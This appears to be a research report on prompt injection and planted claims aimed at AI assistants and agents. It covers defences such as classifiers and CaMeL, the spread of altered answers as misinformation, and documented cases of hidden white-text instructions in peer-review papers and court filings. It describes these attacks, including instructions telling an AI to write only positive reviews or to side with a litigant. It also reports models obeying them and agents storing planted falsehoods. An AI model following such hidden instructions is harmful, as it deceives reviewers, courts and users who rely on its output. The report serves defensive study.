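Luo and colleagues tested a classifier on both instructions and claims. They invented five products in each of 20 consumer categories, one of them clearly the best. Research agents searched a collection of web pages about the products three times and then wrote a report with a top pick. The researchers added three pages to promote the third-best product. In one version, each page praised the product and included an instruction for AI assistants to rank it first. In another, the pages contained no instructions but claimed that a made-up measure of quality mattered most to buyers and that this product scored best on it.

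The classifier flagged every page with an instruction and no harmless pages. With it, the share of reports that chose the promoted product fell from 3.1% (only 5 of 160 runs) to zero, a drop that could be due to chance. It flagged none of the pages about the made-up measure, and the promoted product still came first in 20.0% of reports, the same share as without the classifier. Checking every page also increased the text the models processed by about 69%.

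The agent was simple and the collection was tiny compared with the web, so 20.0% is not an estimate for commercial products. The classifier's failure on the made-up measure is more likely to recur in those products, because any program that looks only for commands would have found none on those pages.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Some designs assume that a model will sometimes obey an injected instruction, and they limit what can happen when it does. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending CaMeL, describes how the original design works.

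CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never receives outside text. The reading model processes web pages and emails, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the reading model's output with a label recording its source and who may see it. Before each action, the software checks these labels against rules that, for example, stop private data from going to a stranger. An instruction on a web page can alter the reading model's output, but cannot reach the planning model or add a step to the program.

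*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, including Debenedetti, 2025) compares CaMeL with related designs. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and emails the result. A malicious calendar entry can't make the assistant write to somebody else. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't stop an instruction hidden in the entry from "altering the content of the email", so the boss could receive a false schedule from the user.

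*CaMeLoT* describes the same limit in terms of the program, where an injection can "only alter the value bound to a variable". When a user asks a question, that value is the answer. In the water-filter story, the planning model would write a program to search for the filter, summarise any safety problems and show the summary to the writer, exactly as the writer requested. The reading model would then find the hidden comment and report a recall, and the software would deliver the false report without breaking any rule.

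David C recommends a simpler version of the same principle, in which a model processing someone's text has no more privileges than that person. This is good protection for an assistant that can send money, but an assistant that only answers questions has few privileges to remove, and its answer can still be wrong.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design that better protects answers drawn from several pages. A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted result, such as a number or a yes or no. Another program or model then combines the results. A malicious page can falsify the result for that page but can't pass on an instruction to ignore the others, so an instruction to leave out bad reviews would fail. The restriction also rules out ordinary written summaries, because free text could carry the instruction to the next stage. The design doesn't stop planted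 claims, since a false report of a recall would still produce a yes if the question is whether the page reports one.

Fixed plans also suit research poorly. A research agent has to choose its next search based on what it has read, so it can't complete its plan before seeing any outside text. Luo and colleagues conclude that designs like CaMeL can protect actions such as sending the finished report but not the direction of the research.

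### What would protect the truth of an answer

Comparing sources works well when honest pages outnumber the planted ones and address the same point. Luo and colleagues also tested pages that called the promoted product the best, with no instruction and no made-up measure. The agents read these pages in every run and nearly always cited them. But they never chose the promoted product when there were plenty of honest pages, and chose it in 6% of reports when there were few. The made-up measure was more successful because no honest page discussed it.

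Luo and colleagues tried three ways of making the agents more careful:

| Defence | Best product chosen, no attack | Promoted product chosen, injected instruction | Promoted product chosen, made-up measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Drop searches that stray from the question | 100% | 1.9% | 20.0% |
| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 86.2% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| Label claims that trace back to one site | 100% | 3.1% | 15.0% |

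Cross-checking was the only method that greatly reduced the effect of the planted claims, but it left some reports without a recommendation. This happened in 12.5% of reports with no attack, which accounts for nearly all the correct answers lost, and in 22.5% under attack. Luo and colleagues count this against the method because the agent avoided error mostly by drawing fewer conclusions. Someone worried about false statements may find this acceptable, since a report that recommends nothing is less useful but doesn't mislead anyone about which product is best.

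Labelling claims from a single site did not reduce accuracy, but an attack adapted to the labelling removed almost all its benefit, because two websites are not necessarily independent sources. Luo and colleagues also cite a test of ten search agents by Bi and colleagues, in which false pages that supported one another made the agents worse at recognising suspicious evidence.

Counting only top picks also misses part of the effect. With no defence, the made-up measure appeared in 97.5% of reports. DeepSeek's model mentioned it every time, but it seldom affected the ranking, so its readers usually received the right recommendation along with a made-up criterion.

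A recall is harder to check by comparing reviews, because most reviews of a water filter don't mention recalls, and the omission isn't evidence for or against the claim. An assistant could refuse to report a recall until it had found a notice on the manufacturer's site or in an official register. That would stop the false statement whether it came from an injected instruction or a planted claim, but would also delay genuine warnings that had appeared in only one place.

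Showing citations helps in some cases. If the hidden comment has altered an answer, a reader who opens the forum thread will see no mention of a recall and may become suspicious. But if a visitor has planted the claim in the visible text, the reader will find it and may take it as confirmation. Software that checks citations has the same weakness, because it tests whether an answer matches its source, not whether the source is true. Citations also can't reveal what an instruction has made the model leave out, and they can be inaccurate even without an attack. According to Luo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that citations fully supported only about half the sentences in the answers of AI search engines.

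An assistant can also warn the user that a page contains instructions to AI systems. Even when the model hasn't followed them, the user learns something about the page's author. But the warning depends on the model or a classifier detecting the instructions, and in Khodayari and colleagues' tests, a model that followed them usually gave no warning. A planted claim wouldn't trigger this warning. A general notice that AI can make mistakes covers both planted claims and instructions, but it doesn't identify which sentence to doubt. Luo and colleagues say more research is needed on how to present uncertainty and conflicting evidence to users.

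### Whether the problem can be solved

The companies that build the leading assistants don't promise a complete solution to prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI compared it to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", although it expected to keep reducing the risk. Gavish, of Google's AI security team, wrote in April 2026 that it is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". When presenting Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem", but said it was aiming for agents that could handle valuable tasks without significant risk.

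David C argues that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its authority to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. Programmers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they do not distinguish instructions from data. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks and, where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, considering not using a language model.

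More recent results have led to more optimistic headlines, such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to the article, Opus 5's perfect score in browser tests held only with auto mode on. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Similarly, in Anthropic's later browser test of Fable 5.1, no attacks succeeded with auto mode on, but some did without it. These results are good evidence that layers of defence can stop a given set of attacks on a browser agent. OpenAI and David C were writing about whether anyone can guarantee protection against untried attacks, so these results don't contradict them.

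Protection can also lapse when a deployer switches to another model version or supplier. *AI Insights*, guidance from the British government, warns that safeguards rarely transfer fully from one to another, so the deployer needs to test its defences again. Those tests would have to include planted claims as well as injected instructions to show how well the new model protects users from false answers.

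## How an altered answer becomes published misinformation

An altered answer at first reaches only the person who asked. It becomes published misinformation when a person or program makes it available to others. The ways this happens differ mainly in whether anyone reads the answer first.

| Route | Who can check the text first | Cause of the falsehood in the best recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A user repeats the answer | The user | No false answer documented |
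| A writer puts it in an article | The writer and any editor | Errors by the model |
| Software posts it | Nobody | Not established |
| A search page shows it to everyone who asks | Nobody | A planted claim, made worse by the model |
| A link preview carries it | Nobody | Injected instructions exist, but no known case of spread |
| Another assistant cites the published version | That assistant, if it compares sources | A planted claim |
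| Agents pass it to other agents | The agents that receive it | Injected instructions, with unknown effect |

### People who repeat or publish an answer

On the social network X, people use answers from its AI assistant, Grok, to argue with one another. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares 50 replies that used Grok to correct a false claim with 50 corrections people made themselves. Because the sample includes only replies to claims that independent fact-checkers had already found false, it shows that people pass on Grok's verdicts but not how often they pass on a wrong one.

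Most people who receive an answer probably don't check it. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). That figure is self-reported, and users who sometimes click may still leave most answers unchecked. The number of people affected is growing. A survey by the media regulator Ofcom found that one in five Britons now use AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, according to *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026).

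Clicking doesn't always help either. The same article cites an October 2025 audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. It found significant problems in 45% of AI assistants' news answers and sourcing problems in 31%. These percentages don't show how many of the problems, if any, came from planted pages.

When a writer uses an assistant, the writer and an editor both have a chance to catch a false statement before it is published. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

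False positives can't explain much of this. An outside test put Pangram's false positive rate at 0.08%, which would mean that about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles were flagged wrongly.

Of the articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated, 41% contained hallucinations, so whoever checked them before publication missed many errors. Readers had little reason to be more careful, because only seven of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues examined by hand disclosed the use of AI. The researchers attribute the errors to the model, but an article's text wouldn't normally show whether the writer's assistant had invented a statement or read it on a planted page.

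An instruction that makes an assistant leave something out would be even harder for a writer to catch. *When the Source Attacks Back* (Dekens, 2026) describes an analyst who works from public sources and asks an assistant to summarize a hundred pages of forum posts, articles and chat logs. An instruction in one document may have made the assistant skip the post that contradicts the rest, and the analyst's team then spends days pursuing the wrong person. This scenario is plausible, but it is not a documented case.

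Some instructions already on the web are for writing publishable text. Khodayari and colleagues found 998 copies of an instruction to write an editorial on a given topic, on 856 pages. A writer who asked for a summary and received an editorial would probably notice, so the editorial is less likely to be published than a single false sentence in an otherwise good summary.

### Text that nobody reads before it appears

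Grok also publishes its own answers. When a user replies to a post with "@grok is this true?", Grok posts a public answer underneath, usually within seconds and without an editor reading it first. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) notes that one company runs the network where a fake video circulates, the model that assesses it and the interface that displays the assessment. It recommends sending questions about highly viral claims in a war or disaster to a human operator.

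For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. This was a 10% sample of requests containing a few stock phrases, so the total was probably close to half a million. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, which left readers with nothing specific to check.

The error rate of the answers is harder to determine. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which an earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts about 188 posts, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). In Wack and Warren's own check, Perplexity's search model agreed with about four-fifths of Grok's clear verdicts, although two models can share a mistake. Neither comparison shows whether a planted page caused any of the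 wrong answers.

X has a check after publication called Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and rate one another's, and X displays the ones rated highly enough. But Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% of the main posts that people asked Grok about had a displayed note. In the 5,384 cases where the questioned post was itself a reply, just one had a note. Grok's answers are replies too, so the volunteers probably correct very few of them. However, Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, which limits the harm from each mistake.

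A search page can show a false statement to many more people. In June 2026, an AI-generated answer on the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traces the story partly to a Reddit forum whose members post false information for AI systems to absorb, including a favourite claim that Vance had died of rabies. The model also combined its sources badly.

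The falsehood came from a planted claim and an error by the model, with no sign of an injected instruction. The forum's members wanted to draw attention to AI's faults, according to Schurter (2026) in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the forum started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Few readers can have believed that both men had died of rabies without any other news of it, but a false claim about a recalled water filter would raise much less suspicion.

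Link previews, which social networks and messaging services build from a page's metadata, are a more speculative route. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions in OpenGraph, a metadata format used for these previews, and suggest that the instructions could reach AI agents that never open the page. They don't document a case where this spread a falsehood.

An ordinary preview copies the description without using a language model, so people would see the instruction itself. The instruction could work only where an AI system reads or rewrites the preview, but a planted claim could also work in an ordinary preview.

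### Assistants that cite published errors

Once a false answer is published, other assistants can find and cite it. A reader who checks the citation will find an article that makes the claim. If the article's writer got the claim from an assistant, this confirmation is worthless, but neither the reader nor the second assistant can easily detect that. An editor who asks a different assistant to check the story may get the same false claim back, with the publication's own article cited as evidence.

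The clearest example of assistants citing one another is still from early 2023, when search chatbots used each other's misinformation as a source. The best recent case is Thomas Germain's hot-dog claim, which may have gained support even from a BBC article debunking it. The human writers in that loop knew the claim was false, but the AI-written newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues found could feed a loop in which nobody knows that a claim is false.

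Assistants also cite sources that were unreliable from the start. In July 2026, Euronews reported another instance of planted claims reaching answers, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). But an assistant can stop a falsehood that a search engine would pass on. NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026).

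That result is encouraging in the case of well-known propaganda, which journalists have often debunked by the time a chatbot searches for it. But a chatbot that searched for an invented recall of an obscure water filter would find no debunking, and the consumer site's article might be the most authoritative page on the subject.

A published falsehood can also enter a model through training, without retrieval. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of various kinds against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires.

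The researchers then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts claimed that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Seven of the nine public briefings made the claim, although most of the questions in the experiment didn't mention arson. The claim also appeared in answers that no longer included the inflated number.

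The posts made up 1.76% of the text in this extra training, a far larger share than one false article would have in a developer's training data. The experiment shows how a false post could resurface in a document written for the public, but not how often this happens.

### Agents that pass text to other agents

AI agents now also exchange text with one another. Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in January 2026 for posts by agents instead of people, and Meta bought it in March, according to the news report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026). People write the agents' settings and can post through their accounts, so nobody knows how much of the content is the agents' own. Unless the site or the agent's owner has added filters, the only check on a post that another agent reads is that agent's own model.

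The best-documented injection campaign took place on 31 January. In *When Agents Talk*, Cheong, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks. They found that 1,884 of them, from two accounts probably controlled by one person, contained commands for agents to upvote posts and follow accounts, written to imitate hidden system instructions. More than a thousand of these posts appeared within one minute.

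The campaign sought popularity and did not promote a particular falsehood, but a similar instruction could win upvotes for a false post and so put it in front of more agents. The top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, according to research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

Cheong and colleagues classed 18.28% of all posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were in the "manipulative" category, which they warn their classifier may have overcounted, and only 1.48% of posts were explicitly malicious. The study is good evidence that agents encounter injected instructions, but it did not measure whether any agent obeyed them and doesn't show how far a false statement travels from one agent to the next.

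Planted claims can influence agents even when they contain no instructions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested this in a closed replica of Moltbook. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software for personal assistants that wake up regularly to check messages, news feeds and other sources. In the version they tested, an agent read this material in the same session it used to talk to its user.

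False posts about software security, finance and academic references changed what the agents later told their users in up to 61% of cases. Apparent agreement among other accounts influenced the agents most. When agents saved notes, the false information entered long-term memory in up to 91% of cases and influenced later sessions in up to 76%. These are the highest rates from any condition. OpenClaw's developers have since considered removing some of the background material from the session.

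Zhang and colleagues call one consequence "source laundering". An agent that searches at a user's request will probably cite its source, but one that picked up the same claim days earlier may present it as its own knowledge, with no reference for the user to check. If it then repeats the claim on the network, it looks to other agents like another independent source.

### An illustrative calculation

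Suppose that people ask assistants a million questions on some subject, and that 1% of the searches retrieve a page with an injected instruction. The instruction survives text extraction 70% of the time, close to the four out of six that survived in Saxton's test. Models then comply 3.9% of the time, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured for plain text. The number of altered answers is:

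$$1{,}000{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.7\times 0.039=273$$

If people or programs publish 5% of these, the result is about 14 published items. Each item may lead to others, as when a second site copies the story. Let *R* be the average number of new items that each one causes directly. The first 14 lead to 14*R* more, those lead to 14*R*², and so on. For any *R* below 1, the total approaches a limit:

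$$14+14R+14R^2+\dots=\frac{14}{1-R}$$

With *R* = 0.5, the total is about 27, using the unrounded starting figure. With *R* = 0.9, it would be about 137. If *R* is 1 or more, the formula gives no limit, and the story keeps spreading until people lose interest or somebody corrects it.

Even a few published items can reach many people. If each of the 27 items has 1,000 readers, together they reach about 27,000 people, roughly a hundred times the number who received an altered answer directly.

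The 1%, the 5% and the values of *R* are invented, so the result is not a forecast. The 3.9% was measured, but it includes instructions to print nonsense, and nobody would publish that output by mistake. It may also reflect some losses from text extraction, in which case the calculation counts them twice.

The estimate also depends heavily on the type of attack. In tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, models recommended the attacker's choice only 0.3% of the time after reading a hidden instruction. At that rate, the same million questions would produce 21 altered answers and about one published item. A visible page that imitated an authoritative institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, which would produce 1,420 altered answers and 71 published items before any copying. Text extraction would not remove such a page.

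The calculation so far applies when the assistant writes a new answer for each person. A search company could instead write one summary, store it and show it to all 10,000 people whose query retrieves the page. The chance that this summary is altered is 0.7 × 0.039, or about 2.7%. The expected number of people who see an altered answer is still 273, but about 97 times out of 100 nobody sees one, and the other three times all 10,000 people do.

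An attacker who planted pages on 100 unrelated subjects would have about a 94% chance of altering at least one stored summary, if the outcomes were independent. But a stored summary is also easier for the company to check and correct than 10,000 separate conversations, because the company can check a single text before showing it to anybody, and a correction reaches every later reader.

Real answers probably fall between these two extremes. The same instruction tends to work repeatedly on the same model, so when one answer is wrong, others written separately would often be wrong too.

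### Why nobody has traced a complete case

There is evidence for each step between a planted web instruction and a falsehood that many people believe, but no published case traces a single false statement through all of them. Mark Riedl's hidden request changed Bing's answers, but it was a harmless joke. The rabies story reached a public search page, but it began with a planted claim rather than an instruction.

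The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a successful case would leave few traces. To prove one, an investigator would need the page as the assistant received it, the assistant's answer, and evidence that the publisher relied on that answer. The first two may exist only in the assistant company's records and the user's private conversation. The publisher may not know that the error began with an assistant, and newspapers seldom disclose that they used one.

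The page may also have changed. About a third of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in page text in October 2025 were gone by January 2026. If the site showed a different version to AI systems, a public archive may never have captured the instruction.

Even with a copy of the page, the investigator would have to test the same model with and without the instruction to show that the instruction caused the false statement, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The published sentence is little help in tracing the source. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, models sometimes dropped the false number, the detail that would most easily have identified the original posts.

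Page views and shares show that people saw a statement, but not whether they believed it or had already heard it elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to survey readers while the story was still circulating, before anyone knew that it had started with an injected instruction.

Researchers can trace an altered answer much more easily when they plant the text themselves. In the earbuds test, Andre Alpar used verification codes to identify which assistant had obeyed the hidden instruction, but the codes don't track what happens to the answer afterward. To follow a falsehood further, researchers would have to let it reach the public, and Zhang and colleagues built their closed replica partly to avoid exposing real agents to manipulated posts.

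## Two documented cases: peer review and court filings

Conferences, journals and courts keep the documents they receive and know who submitted them, so an investigator can trace a hidden instruction in a manuscript or court filing much further than one on a web page. The reader also gives the document to the AI system directly, so the instruction reaches the system without a search.

### Hidden requests for praise in research papers

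In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. Many venues forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to a chatbot, partly because the manuscripts are confidential, but some reviewers do it anyway. Some authors took advantage of this by putting instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) dates the discovery to June 2025, when people found such instructions in papers on a preprint server, a site where researchers post work before review. One instruction, in white text at the end of a paper, told the AI to write only a positive review and leave out any negatives. Leading conferences had already accepted some of the papers.

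Collu and colleagues describe three motives an author may have for hiding instructions in a paper: to win a favourable review, to make the chatbot refuse so that the reviewer has to read the paper, and to leave a mark in the review that proves a chatbot wrote it. Some commentators defended the authors, arguing that a reviewer who breaks the rules has no right to an honest answer from a chatbot. That defence fits the second and third motives better than the first, because an author who asks for praise gains from the reviewer's misconduct instead of exposing it.

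### Three experiments

Three groups tested these instructions in August and September 2025. Collu and colleagues first had GPT-4o review two papers that a conference had rejected, five times each with the white-text instruction and five times without it. With the instruction, one paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10, and the other's stayed at 8. Every review still listed weaknesses.

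They then wrote stronger instructions and tested them on 26 rejected papers with GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The new instructions generally worked, but success depended heavily on formatting suited to each model. The instructions that real authors had used were weaker or had no effect.

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from two conferences. Hidden, general requests for a good review raised the scores only modestly and left the lists of strengths and weaknesses largely unchanged. Instructions aimed at a particular part of the review form, such as the rating or the weaknesses, changed the reviews substantially.

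*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports the largest effects. Ten models each reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024. They reviewed the papers with no injection, with a short note calling the paper really good, and with one calling it really bad. The table gives the share of ratings that favoured acceptance, including borderline ones.

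| Model | No injection | Note praising the paper | Note criticising the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% |
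| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Human reviewers had favoured acceptance in 43% of their ratings. Without any injection, seven of the ten models favoured it more often than that, even though Keuper had told them that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. The other three models' stricter ratings are poor evidence of good judgment, because more than half of them were scores that don't exist on the conference's form.

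Most of the generous models already had high acceptance rates, so the note criticising the paper is a better test of how easily they could be swayed. It cut the acceptance rate to zero for five models. A real author would have no reason to plant such a note in their own paper, but the result shows that two short sentences could outweigh the whole manuscript.

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini was too generous, mainly to papers that human reviewers had rated low, even though the researchers told the model to be critical and gave it sample papers to illustrate each score. A reviewer who pastes a weak paper into a chatbot may therefore get a favourable review even if the paper contains no hidden instructions, so a favourable review is not evidence of an injection.

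The two studies got different results on how easily a general request for praise sways GPT-5-mini, probably because their set-ups differed. Keuper put the note at the start of the user's message, ahead of the paper, where the model could easily take it for the reviewer's own opinion. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues embedded their instructions in the papers, as an author would, and also gave the model sample papers to compare each manuscript against. Their result is better evidence about a careful reviewer's assistant, but neither result is much evidence about the models of late 2026.

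Keuper separately tested whether hidden text survives when software reads a PDF. White or tiny text reached ChatGPT but not Google's Gemini website, which seemed to read an image of each page. The same author's trick could therefore work on one reviewer's chatbot but not on another's.

### How conferences divided the blame

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues noted in 2025 that many conferences and publishers had no explicit rule against hiding instructions in a submission. ICLR banned manipulative injections for its 2026 conference, according to Keuper. ICLR also required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and declared them "ultimately responsible" for its output.

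The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let its 2026 reviewers choose between two policies or accept either. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. ICML expects authors to review in return, so they must nominate a qualified reviewer with each submission, and ICML can reject reviewers' own papers if they fail in their duties. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* adds that the organisers may share violators' names with other conferences and journals.

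Under these rules, authors are responsible for hiding text and reviewers for relying on a chatbot, and neither can use the other's misconduct as an excuse. Conferences cannot enforce such rules against the companies whose chatbots follow the hidden instructions.

Publishers can also act after publication. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a biomechanics paper over a hidden prompt. The paper's authors had confirmed inserting it, according to Tomorrow’s Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

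A ban on hidden text doesn't cover every way of influencing an AI reviewer. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that rewording a paper's abstract raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The rewording cost about a dollar per paper and left the science unchanged. It looks like ordinary editing, so a conference would find no hidden text and have little basis for a punishment.

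### Organisers who hid instructions themselves

ICML's organisers used the same technique to catch reviewers. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of picking a given pair was below one in ten billion, so a review that contained both was very unlikely to be a coincidence. A person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

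The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. The rejections also affected co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing.

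This is unusually good evidence that an injected instruction can get past both a model and a person. In each of the 795 cases, a model followed hidden text and a reviewer submitted the result under their own name. The phrases were harmless, but the reviewers either didn't notice them or saw no reason to remove them. A false sentence about the paper might have ended up in a review in the same way.

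Before the deadline, the organisers tested their instruction on leading models, and most followed it more than 80% of the time. By contrast, Khodayari and colleagues measured a compliance rate of 1.6% for instructions already on the web. The organisers' instruction only added to the user's task, as did the sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz.

The 1% figure is a poor measure of how many reviewers broke the rule, because the trap catches only those who upload the PDF and keep the phrases. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) describes an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Some of them may have used one without uploading the paper.

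The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) adopted the method later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer argues that presuming bad faith and setting a trap for reviewers damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of pasted reviews.

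When Auer converted a paper to a Word document, the hidden text became visible, and he recommended rejection because he assumed the authors had planted it. He withdrew the recommendation after finding similar text in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer who never asked could have blamed innocent authors.

### A warning to the courts

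The hidden text in research papers prompted Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, to ask whether litigants might try the same thing. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, he warned that a hidden instruction in a PDF might bias a summary towards one side, make an automated check approve a defective filing, or move a case up the queue. He called this a thought exercise and acknowledged that suppliers of court software might already remove hidden text.

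About a year later, a case in Connecticut confirmed the concern. Matthew Elliott, who was suing a company called New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, had asked for a default, a finding against a defendant who fails to take a required step. The court's chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed a new motion with instructions in tiny white letters for any AI model reviewing the document to make its output agree with the filing and to work towards reversing the clerk's decision. A second filing contained a shorter version of the instructions.

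Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). He ordered Elliott to explain them at a hearing on 4 August. Elliott kept hiding text in filings after the order, including a joke in one and a link to a cartoon clip in another.

Elliott told the court that the instructions were an audit to find out whether an AI system was reading the filings. In an email quoted in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026), Elliott argued that either the court had no such system and nobody would find the text, or it had one and the audit would confirm it. This leaves out the outcome that makes the text dangerous, in which a system follows the instructions and a judge or an opposing lawyer relies on its slanted summary without knowing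 why it is slanted. An auditor could also have requested something harmless, as ICML's organisers did, instead of agreement.

Spader rejected the explanation. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August at length. The court did not use AI to review filings, so the instruction had not affected any ruling, but Spader wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt". He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side has no chance to answer.

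Connecticut's new court rules on AI offered little help, because they require people to check an AI system's output and don't mention tampering with its input. Spader relied instead on the court's general power over its own proceedings and on the duty of candour that everyone who files a document owes the court. He took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now deliver every document on paper, but the lawsuit can continue. Paper filing may also work as a technical defence, since white text disappears in print.

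Spader himself had used AI to translate a Brazilian ruling and check legal authorities while preparing the decision. He welcomed such uses as long as a person remains responsible for the result. The decision therefore places duties on both the person who plants an instruction and the person who relies on an AI system's output, much as the conference rules do.

In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, ruled on an employment claim that contained white text aimed at the opposing side. The text instructed AI tools to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged, according to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026). The judge imposed a penalty of 10% of the value of the claim, or roughly R$84,250 based on the value of about R$842,500 given in Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. In July, a court in Bahia sanctioned another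 lawyer after the court's AI system, Galileu, detected a hidden prompt, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

### Whether the same approach would work on the web

Of the principles in these two cases, responsibility for signed work applies best to prompt injection. The writer in the water-filter story resembles a reviewer who submits a chatbot's text, because both signed something they could have checked. An editor can hold the writer responsible for the article even if nobody finds out who posted the comment. But most people who ask an assistant a question don't sign anything, and just believe the answer or repeat it to a friend.

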